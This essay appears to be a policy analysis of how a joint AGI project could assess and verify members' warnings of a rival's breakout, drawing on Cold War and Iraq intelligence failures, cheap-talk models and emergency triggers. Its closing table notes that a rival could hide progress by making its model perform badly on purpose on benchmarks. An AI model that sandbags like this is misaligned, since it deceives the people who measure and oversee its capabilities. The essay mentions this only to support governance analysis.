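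The Manhattan Project's purpose had been shifting for some time. American planners had apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943 without telling the scientists, according to IEER's *Always the Target*. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was forbidden to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. A suspension of vetoes could likewise outlast its justification, especially if only a few officials saw the newer intelligence about the rival.

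### The Soviet bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, expecting its first atomic bomb later than it came. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became the CIA's analytical branch, forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). Its analysts produced another paper with the same date three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive.

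Analysts underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could make bomb material, mainly because they assumed it would be short of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. But the Soviets were already using poorer ore from the Urals.

There was good evidence against the assumption. In January 1947 an informant reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of this purity can separate uranium metal from ore, and there was no other use for so much of it. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported the informant. The analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviets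 had too little uranium to build them.

They also relied on the American timetable. The Soviets had help from spies and captured German scientists, and knew a bomb would work. A rival laboratory that stole the joint project's research, or saw one of its methods succeed, could likewise move faster than the project had.

Chips now play a similar role in forecasts about China to the one uranium played then. Huawei's small share of computing capacity is real evidence that Chinese laboratories face a handicap. But a forecast based entirely on that evidence could fail if the laboratories smuggled in more chips than anyone knew or found ways to need fewer. Analysts might also explain away contrary evidence, as they did with the calcium.

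The surprise of 1949 helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending, but the underestimates continued. The Soviet Union conducted its first thermonuclear test in August 1953, only nine months after the first American one. That test also shocked the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

### The missile gap

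In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By the end of the year the CIA was forecasting 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and the US Air Force was forecasting 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

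Three official estimates allow later forecasts to be compared: the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, its *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and one in the State Department's historical collection with figures for October 1963. All the numbers are for ICBMs on launchers or launchers ready to fire.

| Forecast | For | Majority view | Air Force view | Later estimate |
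| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 |
| 1959 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 105–120 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | About 250 | 105–120 |

The 1959 forecast for mid-1961 was at least five times too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the real number of missiles at four, which would make the forecast at least 35 times too high. By 1961 the missile gap favoured the United States.

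Better evidence corrected the estimates of Soviet missiles. The first fully successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Settling most of the argument still took another year, because analysts had to show that there were no missiles in places they had not yet photographed, and the Air Force still dissented in September 1961.

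Several things had pushed the estimates up. Until January 1960 the Defense Department gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could build, not what they probably would. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. A rival AI laboratory could also exaggerate its progress, for example to attract investors or deter an attack.

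The politicians are harder to judge. John F. Kennedy received an intelligence briefing on Soviet missiles in July 1960 and was still saying in October that the Soviets would be ahead. Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately take the Air Force's side while the evidence was uncertain. Kennedy might have been reporting the evidence selectively or choosing honestly between experts.

The American agencies at least recorded their disagreements with names and numbers, so anyone could later check who had been right. A joint AGI project could likewise ask its members for written forecasts about rivals and keep them to consult when the next warning comes.

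### Iraq before and after 1991

In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), a presidential inquiry into intelligence on Iraq. They had also underestimated its biological weapons. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq finally admitted that it had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents.

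These misses contributed to the next mistake. Since Iraq had hidden its weapons before, analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding them again. In October 2002 the agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most of them thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The tubes matched ones in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996, but analysts dismissed the idea that they were for rockets as a cover story. Investigators after the 2003 invasion found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991, and no biological weapons stocks.

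Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service refused the Americans direct access to him, saying he would not talk to them and spoke no English. An American official who did meet him, in May 2000, found that he spoke English very well and seemed to have a hangover.

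The agency saw its job as passing on his information and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. They found his story plausible, partly because it fitted what they already believed. Three other informants each gave one report that appeared to support him. The Americans had identified one of the three as a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, so analysts started using it again two months later.

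Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003 without knowing about these problems. A CIA officer recalled warning the agency's director, George Tenet, about Curveball around midnight before the speech, but Tenet did not remember the warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the war began.

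The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments. The Senate's intelligence committee found none either, although Senator Jay Rockefeller thought its definition of pressure was too narrow, according to PBS (2004). *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Crail, 2008) describes a later inquiry in which the same committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence. Many of the officials' general claims about weapons matched the intelligence, but they had sometimes sounded more certain than the analysts. The intelligence contradicted their suggestion that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists. Some Republican members called the inquiry politically motivated.

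The same false warning therefore involved a source who lied, analysts who made honest mistakes, and officials who overstated the evidence. In a joint project, a government might honestly pass on a lie, so its partners would need to know more than whether it was honest. They would also need to know how many independent sources it had, since a hundred reports from one person can look like independent confirmation.

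Members also need a way to reopen a decision. From November 2002 to February 2003, UN inspectors carried out more than 760 inspections in Iraq and reported no evidence of active weapons programmes, but apparently neither the American agencies nor the Bush administration reassessed the October estimate.

### Research on threat inflation

*American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), edited by the political scientists Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, defines threat inflation as elites' attempts to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Under this definition, whether a warning is inflated depends on the evidence available at the time, so an inflated warning can still come true. But applying the definition requires someone to judge what a disinterested analysis would have found, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

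In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), Chaim Kaufmann asked why open debate had not exposed the weak case for war with Iraq. He argued that the White House controlled the intelligence and could release what suited it, and that presidents have special authority on foreign policy. He also argued that the press, independent experts and the opposition did too little to challenge the claims, and that the attacks of September 2001 had made the public more receptive. A joint AGI project would probably have less open debate than the United States had in 2002, because most of the evidence about a rival would be secret.

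Critics of this explanation doubt that better information would have changed much. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argued in 2007 that leading Democrats had already accepted the story of a war on terror, which left them little room to oppose the Iraq war. Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought the intelligence agencies' conclusions were wrong but plausible given how Saddam Hussein had behaved. On that view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

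Research on exaggerated threats also offers little insight into threats that governments ignore. Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) examines why states often respond too weakly to real dangers, and attributes much of this weakness to divisions among their leaders and within society. A project where two members can block a decision could easily have this problem.

### Estimates of the US–China AI gap

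Estimates of China's distance from the United States in AI had already changed a lot before 2026. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. DeepSeek's R1 came out only about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. The month R1 came out, Dario Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's earlier V3 model was close to American models seven to ten months older. In June 2025 David Sacks put the gap at perhaps three to six months.

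The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. By that measure, Schmidt's figure was much too long, Sacks's was slightly too short and Amodei's was about right. Amodei's and Sacks's estimates also suited the policies they favored. Amodei, who wanted strict limits on chip exports, described a lead worth protecting. Sacks wanted China to depend on American chips, and the lead he described was one that export limits had failed to protect.

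The conflicting estimates from 2026 are harder to score. They also mostly cover released models, but a breakout could begin with one that a laboratory has not released.

These errors are small next to the one in 1949, when the date analysts thought most probable was almost four years late. But an error of even three or four months in estimating the gap would be as long as the entire warning period in the story.

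### The direction of error

In these cases, governments both exaggerated and missed threats. American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles, and Iraq's weapons in 2002, when they had little evidence and filled the gaps with assumptions based on what the other side could do or had done before. They underestimated Soviet progress towards a bomb before the 1949 test because they believed the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990 because they had not detected one. A project that automatically discounted every warning would repeat these underestimates.

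The cases are also a biased sample, because historians and official inquiries study spectacular failures much more than accurate estimates. For example, the September 1961 forecast of how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in mid-1963 was about right, and the estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of Europe, hardly changed when better evidence arrived.

The credibility of a warning depends on how often members raise false alarms. Suppose the chance of a breakout within three months is 10%, and members would report 80% of real breakouts. If they would also raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was no breakout, a warning would be about 47% likely to be true, compared with 64% if the false alarm rate were 5%. In the earlier example with v = 0.5, speeding up made sense only if a breakout was more than about 57% likely, so the false alarm rate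 would determine whether a warning justified it. A new project would have no record from which to estimate that rate.

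## Why a member might misreport its private intelligence

How often members raise false alarms would depend partly on what they gain from an alarm and how easily the others can check it. In the story of the three-month warning, the others have one government's conclusion and can't see the evidence behind it, which is how allies usually share intelligence.

### Conclusions without sources

Walsh's *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* distinguishes raw information, such as an intercepted message, from the finished intelligence that analysts produce from it. Ministers rarely look at the raw material. Intercepted military messages are full of jargon and half-stated meanings, so someone has to interpret them, and a government can mislead a partner at that stage without forging anything. Agencies also hide their sources, even from other agencies of the same government,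 because a target that learns how it is being watched can stop the surveillance.

Governments tend to share more finished intelligence than raw, as European Union members do. One exception was the signals intelligence on the Soviet Union that the United States and China exchanged during the Cold War. But national policy, security rules, procedures and culture still limit sharing even between trusted allies, according to the Atlantic Council.

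According to Walsh, a sender can cheat by inventing or altering intelligence, withholding accurate intelligence, or exaggerating the quality of its sources. A recipient can cheat by passing a secret to a third country, or can leak it by accident if a spy works in its government. Publicly shaming a cheat is hard because proving the accusation would usually reveal the secret.

States often deal with this by letting the stronger partner supervise the weaker one. After the Second World War, the United States worked with a German intelligence organisation under Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German army's intelligence on the eastern front. The Americans paid for much of its work but didn't trust it, so they put CIA staff in every department, read all its reports and insisted on knowing its employees' names, which caused much friction. The arrangement lasted until shortly after West Germany joined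 NATO.

The United States supervised Britain more lightly because the two countries wanted similar things. Even so, American staff at listening posts in Britain and its territories gave the United States direct access to most of the raw signals intelligence.

In a joint AGI project, the United States would probably know most about a rival, so its weaker partners would have to supervise it, and they could not do so with money or an occupying army. They would have some protection if the treaty clearly said what each member must share. Walsh thinks the Anglo-American agreement protected Britain in this way, because an American attempt to withhold intelligence would have been an obvious breach.

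### A penalty for false reports

Suppose a hawkish member gains B = 10 from a faster project whether or not the rival is close, perhaps because it expects to control the finished system. If reporting a breakout shortens the review and has no downside for the member, it will report one every time.

The other members learn nothing from a hawkish member's warning if it would have given the same warning whatever its intelligence showed. If they thought there was a 10% chance of a breakout by the rival before the warning, they should still think so afterwards. This also hurts the hawkish member, because the others have no reason to believe it when the danger is real.

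A penalty can make its reports informative. Let F be the cost to the member if the others expose a false report, and d the chance that they do. A false report brings the member B − d·F on average, and an honest one brings it nothing when there is no breakout. Honesty therefore pays only if:

d·F ≥ B

If a member gains B = 10 by lying and the others have a d = 0.25 chance of exposing the lie, the penalty F must be at least 40 to deter it. If the others would expose only one false report in ten, F must be at least 100. The penalty might be a loss of votes, profits or access to the project's models.

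A very high penalty can also discourage honest reports, because the others might punish an honest member by mistake, for example when the rival has slowed down in response to the project. Suppose an honest member values a response to a real breakout at 10. With F = 40, it will not report a real breakout if it expects more than a 25% chance of wrongful punishment. The others can reduce this chance by punishing a member only when its report differs from its own files, rather than whenever the breakout fails to appear, but they would need access to those files.

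The bigger problem is that the others may be unable to collect the penalty. If speeding up gives the member control of a working AGI, it might not care about losing votes in the project that built it. Let s be the chance that speeding up puts the member beyond punishment. The condition becomes d·(1 − s)·F ≥ B, and the necessary penalty rises quickly:

| Chance that the member escapes punishment (s) | Smallest penalty that keeps it honest (F) |
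| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.50 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 400 |
| 1 | No penalty is large enough |

If the largest penalty the partners could impose on the member were 60, they could deter it only if s were no more than a third. The gain B would probably also rise with s, because control of an AGI is worth far more than a shorter review. So the penalty is least useful against a member that uses a false warning to take over the project.

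Checking the report before the vote works better than checking it afterward. If the others have the same 25% chance of spotting a false report, but spot it before agreeing to anything, the member gets its shorter review only 75% of the time, so the penalty F needs to be only 30. The value of s no longer matters, because the others can punish the member while it still depends on them. Checks after the vote can come very late, as they did with the Iraqi informant Curveball.

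### Vague reports

Most governments would be less single-minded than this hawkish member. A more typical one might want to go somewhat faster than its partners but still care how close the rival is. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses this kind of case, where a better-informed sender advises a receiver who then makes the decision. Economists call such advice cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by giving it and the receiver can't verify it.

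In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

Suppose the partners would cut the project's six-month review by anywhere from zero to six months if they knew what the reporting member knows, with every amount equally likely. The member always wants to cut one month more than they do. If the partners took its exact figures at face value, it would add a month to each. They would learn to subtract a month, the member would add two, and soon the figures would be useless.

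The member can still report honestly if its report is less precise. It says "small" if the partners' ideal cut is under one month and "large" otherwise. The partners respond with the average of the reported range, which is half a month for "small" and three and a half months for "large". When the ideal cut is exactly one month, the member wants two months, which is halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which word it uses. For any other ideal cut, it prefers the honest word.

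The number of ranges depends on how far apart the two sides' preferences are. If the member wanted only a week or so more than its partners, it could credibly report three ranges. If it wanted an extra month and a half or more, even the crude report would not be credible. The others should therefore be wary of a very precise warning from a member they know to be hawkish, unless it comes with evidence.

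Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, summarise earlier laboratory experiments with one sender. Reports became less informative as the sender's bias grew, but senders told the truth more often than the theory predicts, and receivers were naive about what they heard. Intelligence agencies are probably less honest and less naive than the participants.

### Several members with different biases

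A second informed member can help a lot. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that if a decision has more than one dimension, a receiver with several senders can generally learn the whole truth, however large the conflicts of interest.

Suppose the project has to decide how much to shorten its review and how tightly to restrict chip sales to the rival's home state. One founder wants to shorten the review too much but has no special interest in chips. Another sells chip-making equipment and wants loose restrictions but has no special interest in the review. The others can follow the equipment seller's advice on the review and the first founder's advice on chips. Neither founder can then influence the decision it is biased about, so neither gains by lying. This requires both founders to know the facts about the rival, which may be unrealistic.

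Vespa and Wilson tested this idea with two experts who knew the correct answer to a two-part question. Each expert recommended an answer to a decision-maker, who had to choose from 129,600 possibilities. When each expert was biased on only one part, decision-makers chose the exact answer just under a quarter of the time and often came close.

The researchers then changed the biases so that the parts overlapped, and the near-perfect results disappeared. The experts still behaved predictably, with most exaggerating in the direction that suited them. A careful decision-maker could have worked out the truth by comparing recommendations across both parts, but participants treated them as separate problems. Members of a joint project would probably do better to put each question to a government with no stake in it than to try to correct for everyone's bias at once.

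Asking many biased sources for a simple yes or no can go badly wrong. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) models many senders, who share the same preferences and each have a weak clue, and one receiver who is more eager to go ahead. Everyone wants to go ahead in a good case, only the receiver does in an intermediate case, and nobody does in a bad case.

With many senders, the receiver's cut-off separates the bad case from the intermediate one, so one sender's answer can change the decision only in those two cases. Because the senders don't want to go ahead in either, each is tempted to say no whatever its clue. Chen finds that as the number of senders grows, each answer conveys almost no information, and that the receiver can't fully learn the truth however many senders there are.

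This could happen if a project director who wanted to speed up polled dozens of agencies in the member countries. The effect might be weaker among nine founders, because Chen's proofs deal with very large groups. Chen's remedy is for the receiver to commit in advance to choosing at random between two majority rules, which any government would find hard to defend to its public.

Whether a member reports truthfully also depends on who receives the report. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, studies senders who each hold a different piece of the information. Their advice is completely uninformative when it goes to a single receiver but can be fully informative when it goes to several. This suggests that members should brief all the founders together instead of reporting separately to the director.

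### Vetoes and honest debate

The founders' vetoes can also make their discussions less honest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (2005) shows this with a three-person jury that must be unanimous to convict.

Suppose three founders must all agree before the project can speed up. Each has looked for signs of a breakout and either found one or not. A cautious founder wants to speed up only if all three have found a sign, while an eager founder wants to if at least one has. Nobody knows for certain which of the others are cautious.

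Suppose an eager founder has found no evidence that the rival is close and is deciding whether to claim that it has. Its claim can change the outcome only if both of the others have found such evidence and at least one of them is cautious. In that situation the eager founder does want to speed up, so the lie helps it. If the others turn out to have found nothing, it can veto the decision whatever it said in the debate, so lying carries no risk.

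Under majority voting the same lie can backfire. If the other two founders are both eager and have found nothing, the founder that lied will learn that nobody has seen any sign of a breakout, but the others will believe its claim and outvote it. The more likely this is, the more reason an eager founder has to tell the truth. By Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula, if each of the others has a 70% chance of being cautious, an eager founder is honest only when the signs are at least about 86% reliable. If the chance is 50% or less, it is honest however weak the signs are.

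They also prove, more generally, that full honesty is possible under unanimity only if everyone knows that all the members would always agree once they had the same information. A project with vetoes probably doesn't meet this condition, because governments that agreed so closely would have little need for them.

In Forethought's draft, the United States can block any major decision alone, so it could exaggerate a threat without risking a speedup it didn't want, which most of its partners could not do. Lower voting thresholds would make exaggeration riskier for members that don't want a speedup. This is an argument for lower thresholds, and so to some extent for suspending vetoes. It has little force against a hawkish member that wants to speed up regardless, because that member would welcome the result.

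The result also depends on members being unable to prove what they say. In later models where members can show each other verifiable evidence and are all equally well informed, unanimity is the only rule that always encourages full disclosure. A project that keeps its vetoes therefore has a particular reason to have members share evidence that the others can check.

Real groups seem to cope with vetoes better than the theory suggests. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) tested groups with common or conflicting interests that decided by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. The voting rules led to significantly different results when groups could not talk before voting, much as theory predicts. Letting them talk shrank these differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule. Participants spoke publicly and consistently revealed what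 they knew.

Talking was free in those experiments. When a later experiment charged participants for communicating, the differences between voting rules came back, and only groups that needed a consensus kept talking a lot. The later experiment may be the better guide to a joint project, where the risk of exposing a source also discourages members from sharing intelligence. None of these experiments had stakes close to those of a breakout.

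### Members that hide a breakout

A dovish member might hide a real breakout because it sells chips to the rival's home state, depends on that state for trade, or sincerely believes that its partners would panic and release a dangerous system. A hawkish member could also withhold intelligence, such as a report that the rival's latest training run has failed.

Hiding a breakout is harder to punish than falsely reporting one, because the other members don't know there is anything to look for. Suppose a dovish member would lose 10 if the project sped up, and the others have only a 5% chance of discovering that it hid a breakout. The penalty would have to be at least 200 to deter it, since 5% of 200 is 10.

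*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic models of direct communication into those where senders can say anything and those where they can withhold evidence but not lie. If partners know that a member has evidence, its refusal to show it is suspicious. But the founders wouldn't know which of them had a spy inside the rival laboratory, so they couldn't tell a member that was hiding something from one that knew nothing.

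If members hide evidence of breakouts, both a warning and the absence of one become less informative. In the earlier example with a 10% false alarm rate, a breakout was about 47% likely after a warning and about 2% likely without one. If dovish members hide half of the breakouts that the project would otherwise learn about, these probabilities become about 31% after a warning and 7% without one. The project then has less justification for acting on a warning, and it is less safe when it receives none.

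A member's known bias can make some of its reports very credible. If a government that would lose from a speedup reports a breakout anyway, the other members should take the report much more seriously. For example, if that government reports only 40% of real breakouts but raises a false alarm just 1% of the time when there is no breakout, its warning should raise the others' estimate of the chance of a breakout from 10% to about 82%.

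### Ways to check a report

All the remedies involve showing the evidence to somebody else, which risks exposing its source. The risk grows with the number of people who see it. If each of the eight other founders has an independent 5% chance of leaking a file, there is a 34% chance that at least one does. If only two outside analysts see it, each with the same 5% chance, the chance of a leak is just under 10%.

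Sharing raw data lets partners draw their own conclusions, and Walsh lists it among the ways states monitor each other. The risk of exposing sources and methods depends on the kind of data. Satellite pictures of a data centre or records of chip shipments reveal little about how a government got them, so members could reasonably show them to everyone. A document from inside the rival laboratory might identify the person who copied it. Even with raw data, a hawkish member can mislead its partners by sharing only the genuine documents that support its case.

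A joint assessment cell, in which analysts from several members work together on the whole file, is the best protection against selective reports, as long as the analysts can see what their hosts rejected as well as what they used. The American staff in Gehlen's organisation had roughly this kind of access. But Gehlen had little choice, whereas the United States would be voluntarily letting its partners see inside its own agencies. It might agree if the cell covered only rival AI projects. Walsh notes that states can limit sharing to topics on which their interests are closest, and that strong states sometimes expose themselves to cheating to win a weaker partner's trust.

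Members can't rely on national parliaments to catch misreported intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* notes that foreign agencies with ties to American intelligence have often escaped congressional oversight.

Inspectors could visit the rival's sites and gather evidence of their own. A member could tell them which building to look at without saying how it knew, so its source would be fairly safe. But the rival or its host government would have to let them in, and either could easily use up most of a three-month warning arguing about the terms. Inspectors can also miss work done on rented computers in another country. They would be more useful if an agreement with the rival's home state gave them access before any alarm.

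Neutral technical analysts would see the file in confidence and give the members only their findings. They could say whether the reports come from one source or several, whether the member's summary matches its file, and whether a laboratory with that much computing power could plausibly automate AI research within three months. This reveals the least about sources, but the members couldn't check the findings, so the analysts' biases would matter. Experts who work for the project might want it to go faster, and experts from a member's national laboratories might share their government's view. The members could reduce the risk of bias by choosing the analysts together before any warning arrives and having them answer the same written questions each time.

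When a report depends on a spy, two or three such analysts seem the best compromise, because they are few enough to keep a secret and their quick check before the vote would make a false report less worthwhile. But they would not catch a breakout that a dovish member never mentioned. To catch that, the members would need a joint cell that constantly looked for breakouts, including in files nobody had asked it to read.

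## Fixed triggers and discretionary declarations

Even if the members could check every report, they would still have to agree on how much evidence amounts to an emergency. They could settle this in advance with an objective trigger, a measurable condition that automatically activates the fast-track authority. Or they could use a discretionary declaration, in which a person or body judges that an emergency exists.

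In legal terms, a fixed trigger is a rule and a discretionary declaration is a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats the difference as mostly one of timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anybody acts, and a judge or official works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often. Breakouts by outside rivals would be rare and probably unlike each other, which favours a standard. But a standard works best with an impartial judge, and a joint AGI project may not have one.

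Both approaches have typical failures:

- A fixed trigger misses dangers that its drafters didn't foresee, and people can game it. If the trigger is a training run of 10^27 operations, a rival can stop at 9 × 10^26. A hawkish member can also push for a threshold that it knows the rival is about to cross.
- Whoever makes a discretionary declaration can abuse the power, as Yoon did in South Korea, or put off using it because declaring an emergency is costly or embarrassing.

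### The oil trigger

During the oil crisis of 1973–74, industrial countries could not mount a joint response, because that would have required a unanimous decision. In 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and gave it a trigger that avoids this problem. The steps, from Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, are:

1. The agency's secretariat finds that the members' oil supply has fallen, or can reasonably be expected to fall, by at least 7% of their normal consumption.
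2. A committee of member governments meets within 48 hours to check the data, and reports to the governing board within another 48 hours.
3. The board meets within 48 hours of getting the report.
4. Unless a special majority of the board decides otherwise within a further 48 hours, the emergency measures go ahead. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7% and share oil with the others.

The process takes at most eight days, after which members have 15 days to act. Stopping the measures requires the agreement of 23 of the 30 countries in the treaty's voting table, which must together hold 60% of the weighted votes. Any eight countries can therefore keep the measures in place. The United States holds almost a quarter of the weighted votes but cannot stop the measures or keep them in place on its own.

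According to the IEA's official history, the founders gave the finding to the secretariat because they wanted neutral officials to make a technical decision. The calculation still needs judgement, since it depends on a forecast of supply and an estimate of the loss. In 1981 the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, also found errors in the system's data.

In 1979 Sweden asked the agency to use the trigger because its supply had fallen by more than 7%. The board found too little support for the request and asked the secretariat to investigate further. The secretariat blamed the shortfall on a severe winter, price controls and technical problems, and several oil companies offered to help. A year later the agency's director wrote to members that the trigger was not meant for strikes, ordinary market movements or shortages that would soon end. The treaty's definition of the trigger included none of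 these exceptions.

The trigger was also a poor measure of disruption because it tracked shortages and not prices. A buyer that loses one supplier bids for oil from others, so a large disruption mainly raises prices and may never cause a 7% shortage anywhere, as Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* points out. The group's supply never fell by close to 7% in the crisis of 1979–81, yet prices doubled during 1979 and reached about $40 a barrel by the end of 1980.

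By the mid-1990s the agency had never activated the sharing system. Its members have instead agreed on six collective actions, mostly releases from their emergency stocks, after judging each disruption separately. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes this assessment but mentions no fixed percentage. The largest action came in March 2026, when war had cut the flow of oil through the Strait of Hormuz from about 20 million barrels a day to a trickle, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* (2026). The agency's head later declined to give exact conditions for another release, according to The Nation Thailand's *IEA warns Iran conflict could trigger an energy crisis*.

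The IEA's trigger was probably still worth having. The sharing system led members to build up stocks, collect data and train staff, all of which they used in the discretionary responses. A joint AGI project might get a similar benefit from a trigger that required it to measure rivals' progress regularly. But the IEA's members could tolerate loose judgement partly because they can buy back the oil they release, while a project can't take back a dangerous system once others have copied it.

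### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank used much stricter conditions in its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which it launched in 2016 after the West African Ebola epidemic. Part of the facility was insurance. Investors bought bonds in 2017 and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions, in which case the money would go to poor countries. For a coronavirus, World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

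- at least 250 cases in total, with more than 20% of them confirmed
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending
- more than one country affected, each with at least 20 deaths
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth, as judged by an outside company

For the purposes of the bonds, the COVID-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019. The company confirmed on 17 April 2020, more than 15 weeks later, that the outbreak had met every condition. The facility then allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries and finished transferring it in September.

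The delay mattered because the cost of containing an outbreak can grow very fast. In 2014 the World Health Organization estimated that an effective response to Ebola would cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*. A 12-week waiting period would also use up almost all of a three-month warning about a rival.

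The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, because the conditions required 20 deaths in a second country and only a few people were known to have died in neighbouring Uganda. The facility also had a cash fund, which its donors could spend at their discretion. The fund paid $50 million towards the same outbreak in 2019, and could transfer money within days of a decision.

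Fixed triggers can work much better than this. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance scheme announced a payout within hours, because it depended broadly on the earthquake's magnitude. The Center for Global Development thinks such schemes succeed when people can measure the trigger at once and understand the risk well, but a breakout meets neither condition. The bonds' drafters also had to satisfy investors, who would have refused to buy if payouts were too easy to trigger. Members that distrust a fast-track authority would likewise press for strict conditions, and could end up with a trigger that goes off too late to be useful.

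### The WHO's declarations

A public health emergency of international concern is the WHO's highest level of alarm apart from a pandemic emergency, a category that governments added in 2024. The International Health Regulations define it as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated response. The definition has no numerical threshold. The WHO's director-general decides whether an event qualifies, normally after asking a committee of outside experts for advice.

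The best-known failures of discretionary declarations have been delays. The WHO learned of Ebola in Guinea in March 2014 but declared an emergency only in August, when more than 900 people had died. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that, according to internal emails, officials had worried about angering the affected countries. In the Congolese outbreak of 2018, the committee advised against a declaration three times, and the director-general made one only in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. The bonds also paid nothing for that outbreak, because their fixed conditions were not met.

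The committee's advice does not bind the director-general, who declared an emergency over mpox in July 2022 although nine of the committee's 15 members opposed it. The director-general can also act before the committee meets. In May 2026, after consulting the affected states, the director-general declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, citing a provision quoted in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*. The WHO published the statement from the committee's first meeting five days later. Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, and WHO (2026) reported updated ones in November after the committee met again.

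The WHO director-general gains very little power by declaring an emergency, because the recommendations that follow are not binding. This may be why the WHO has more often been accused of waiting too long than of inventing an emergency. The head of a joint AGI project would gain much more power from a fast-track authority, so the project could expect more abuse of that authority than the WHO has seen with its declarations.

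### What members could measure about a rival

A fixed trigger for a breakout would need something to measure. There are four obvious candidates:

| Sign | Who can observe it | How a rival can hide it | What algorithmic progress does to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | The laboratory and its cloud provider | Splitting or misreporting a run | A smaller run gives the same capability |
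| Chips and power use | Chip exporters, satellite operators, power companies | Smuggled chips, rented computers abroad | The same data centre can build a stronger system |
| Benchmark scores | Anyone, once the model is public | Keeping the best model private, or making it do badly on purpose | Scores rise with it, until the test is too easy |
| Automated AI research | Staff, whistleblowers, spies | Ordinary secrecy | The sign is itself a cause of faster progress |

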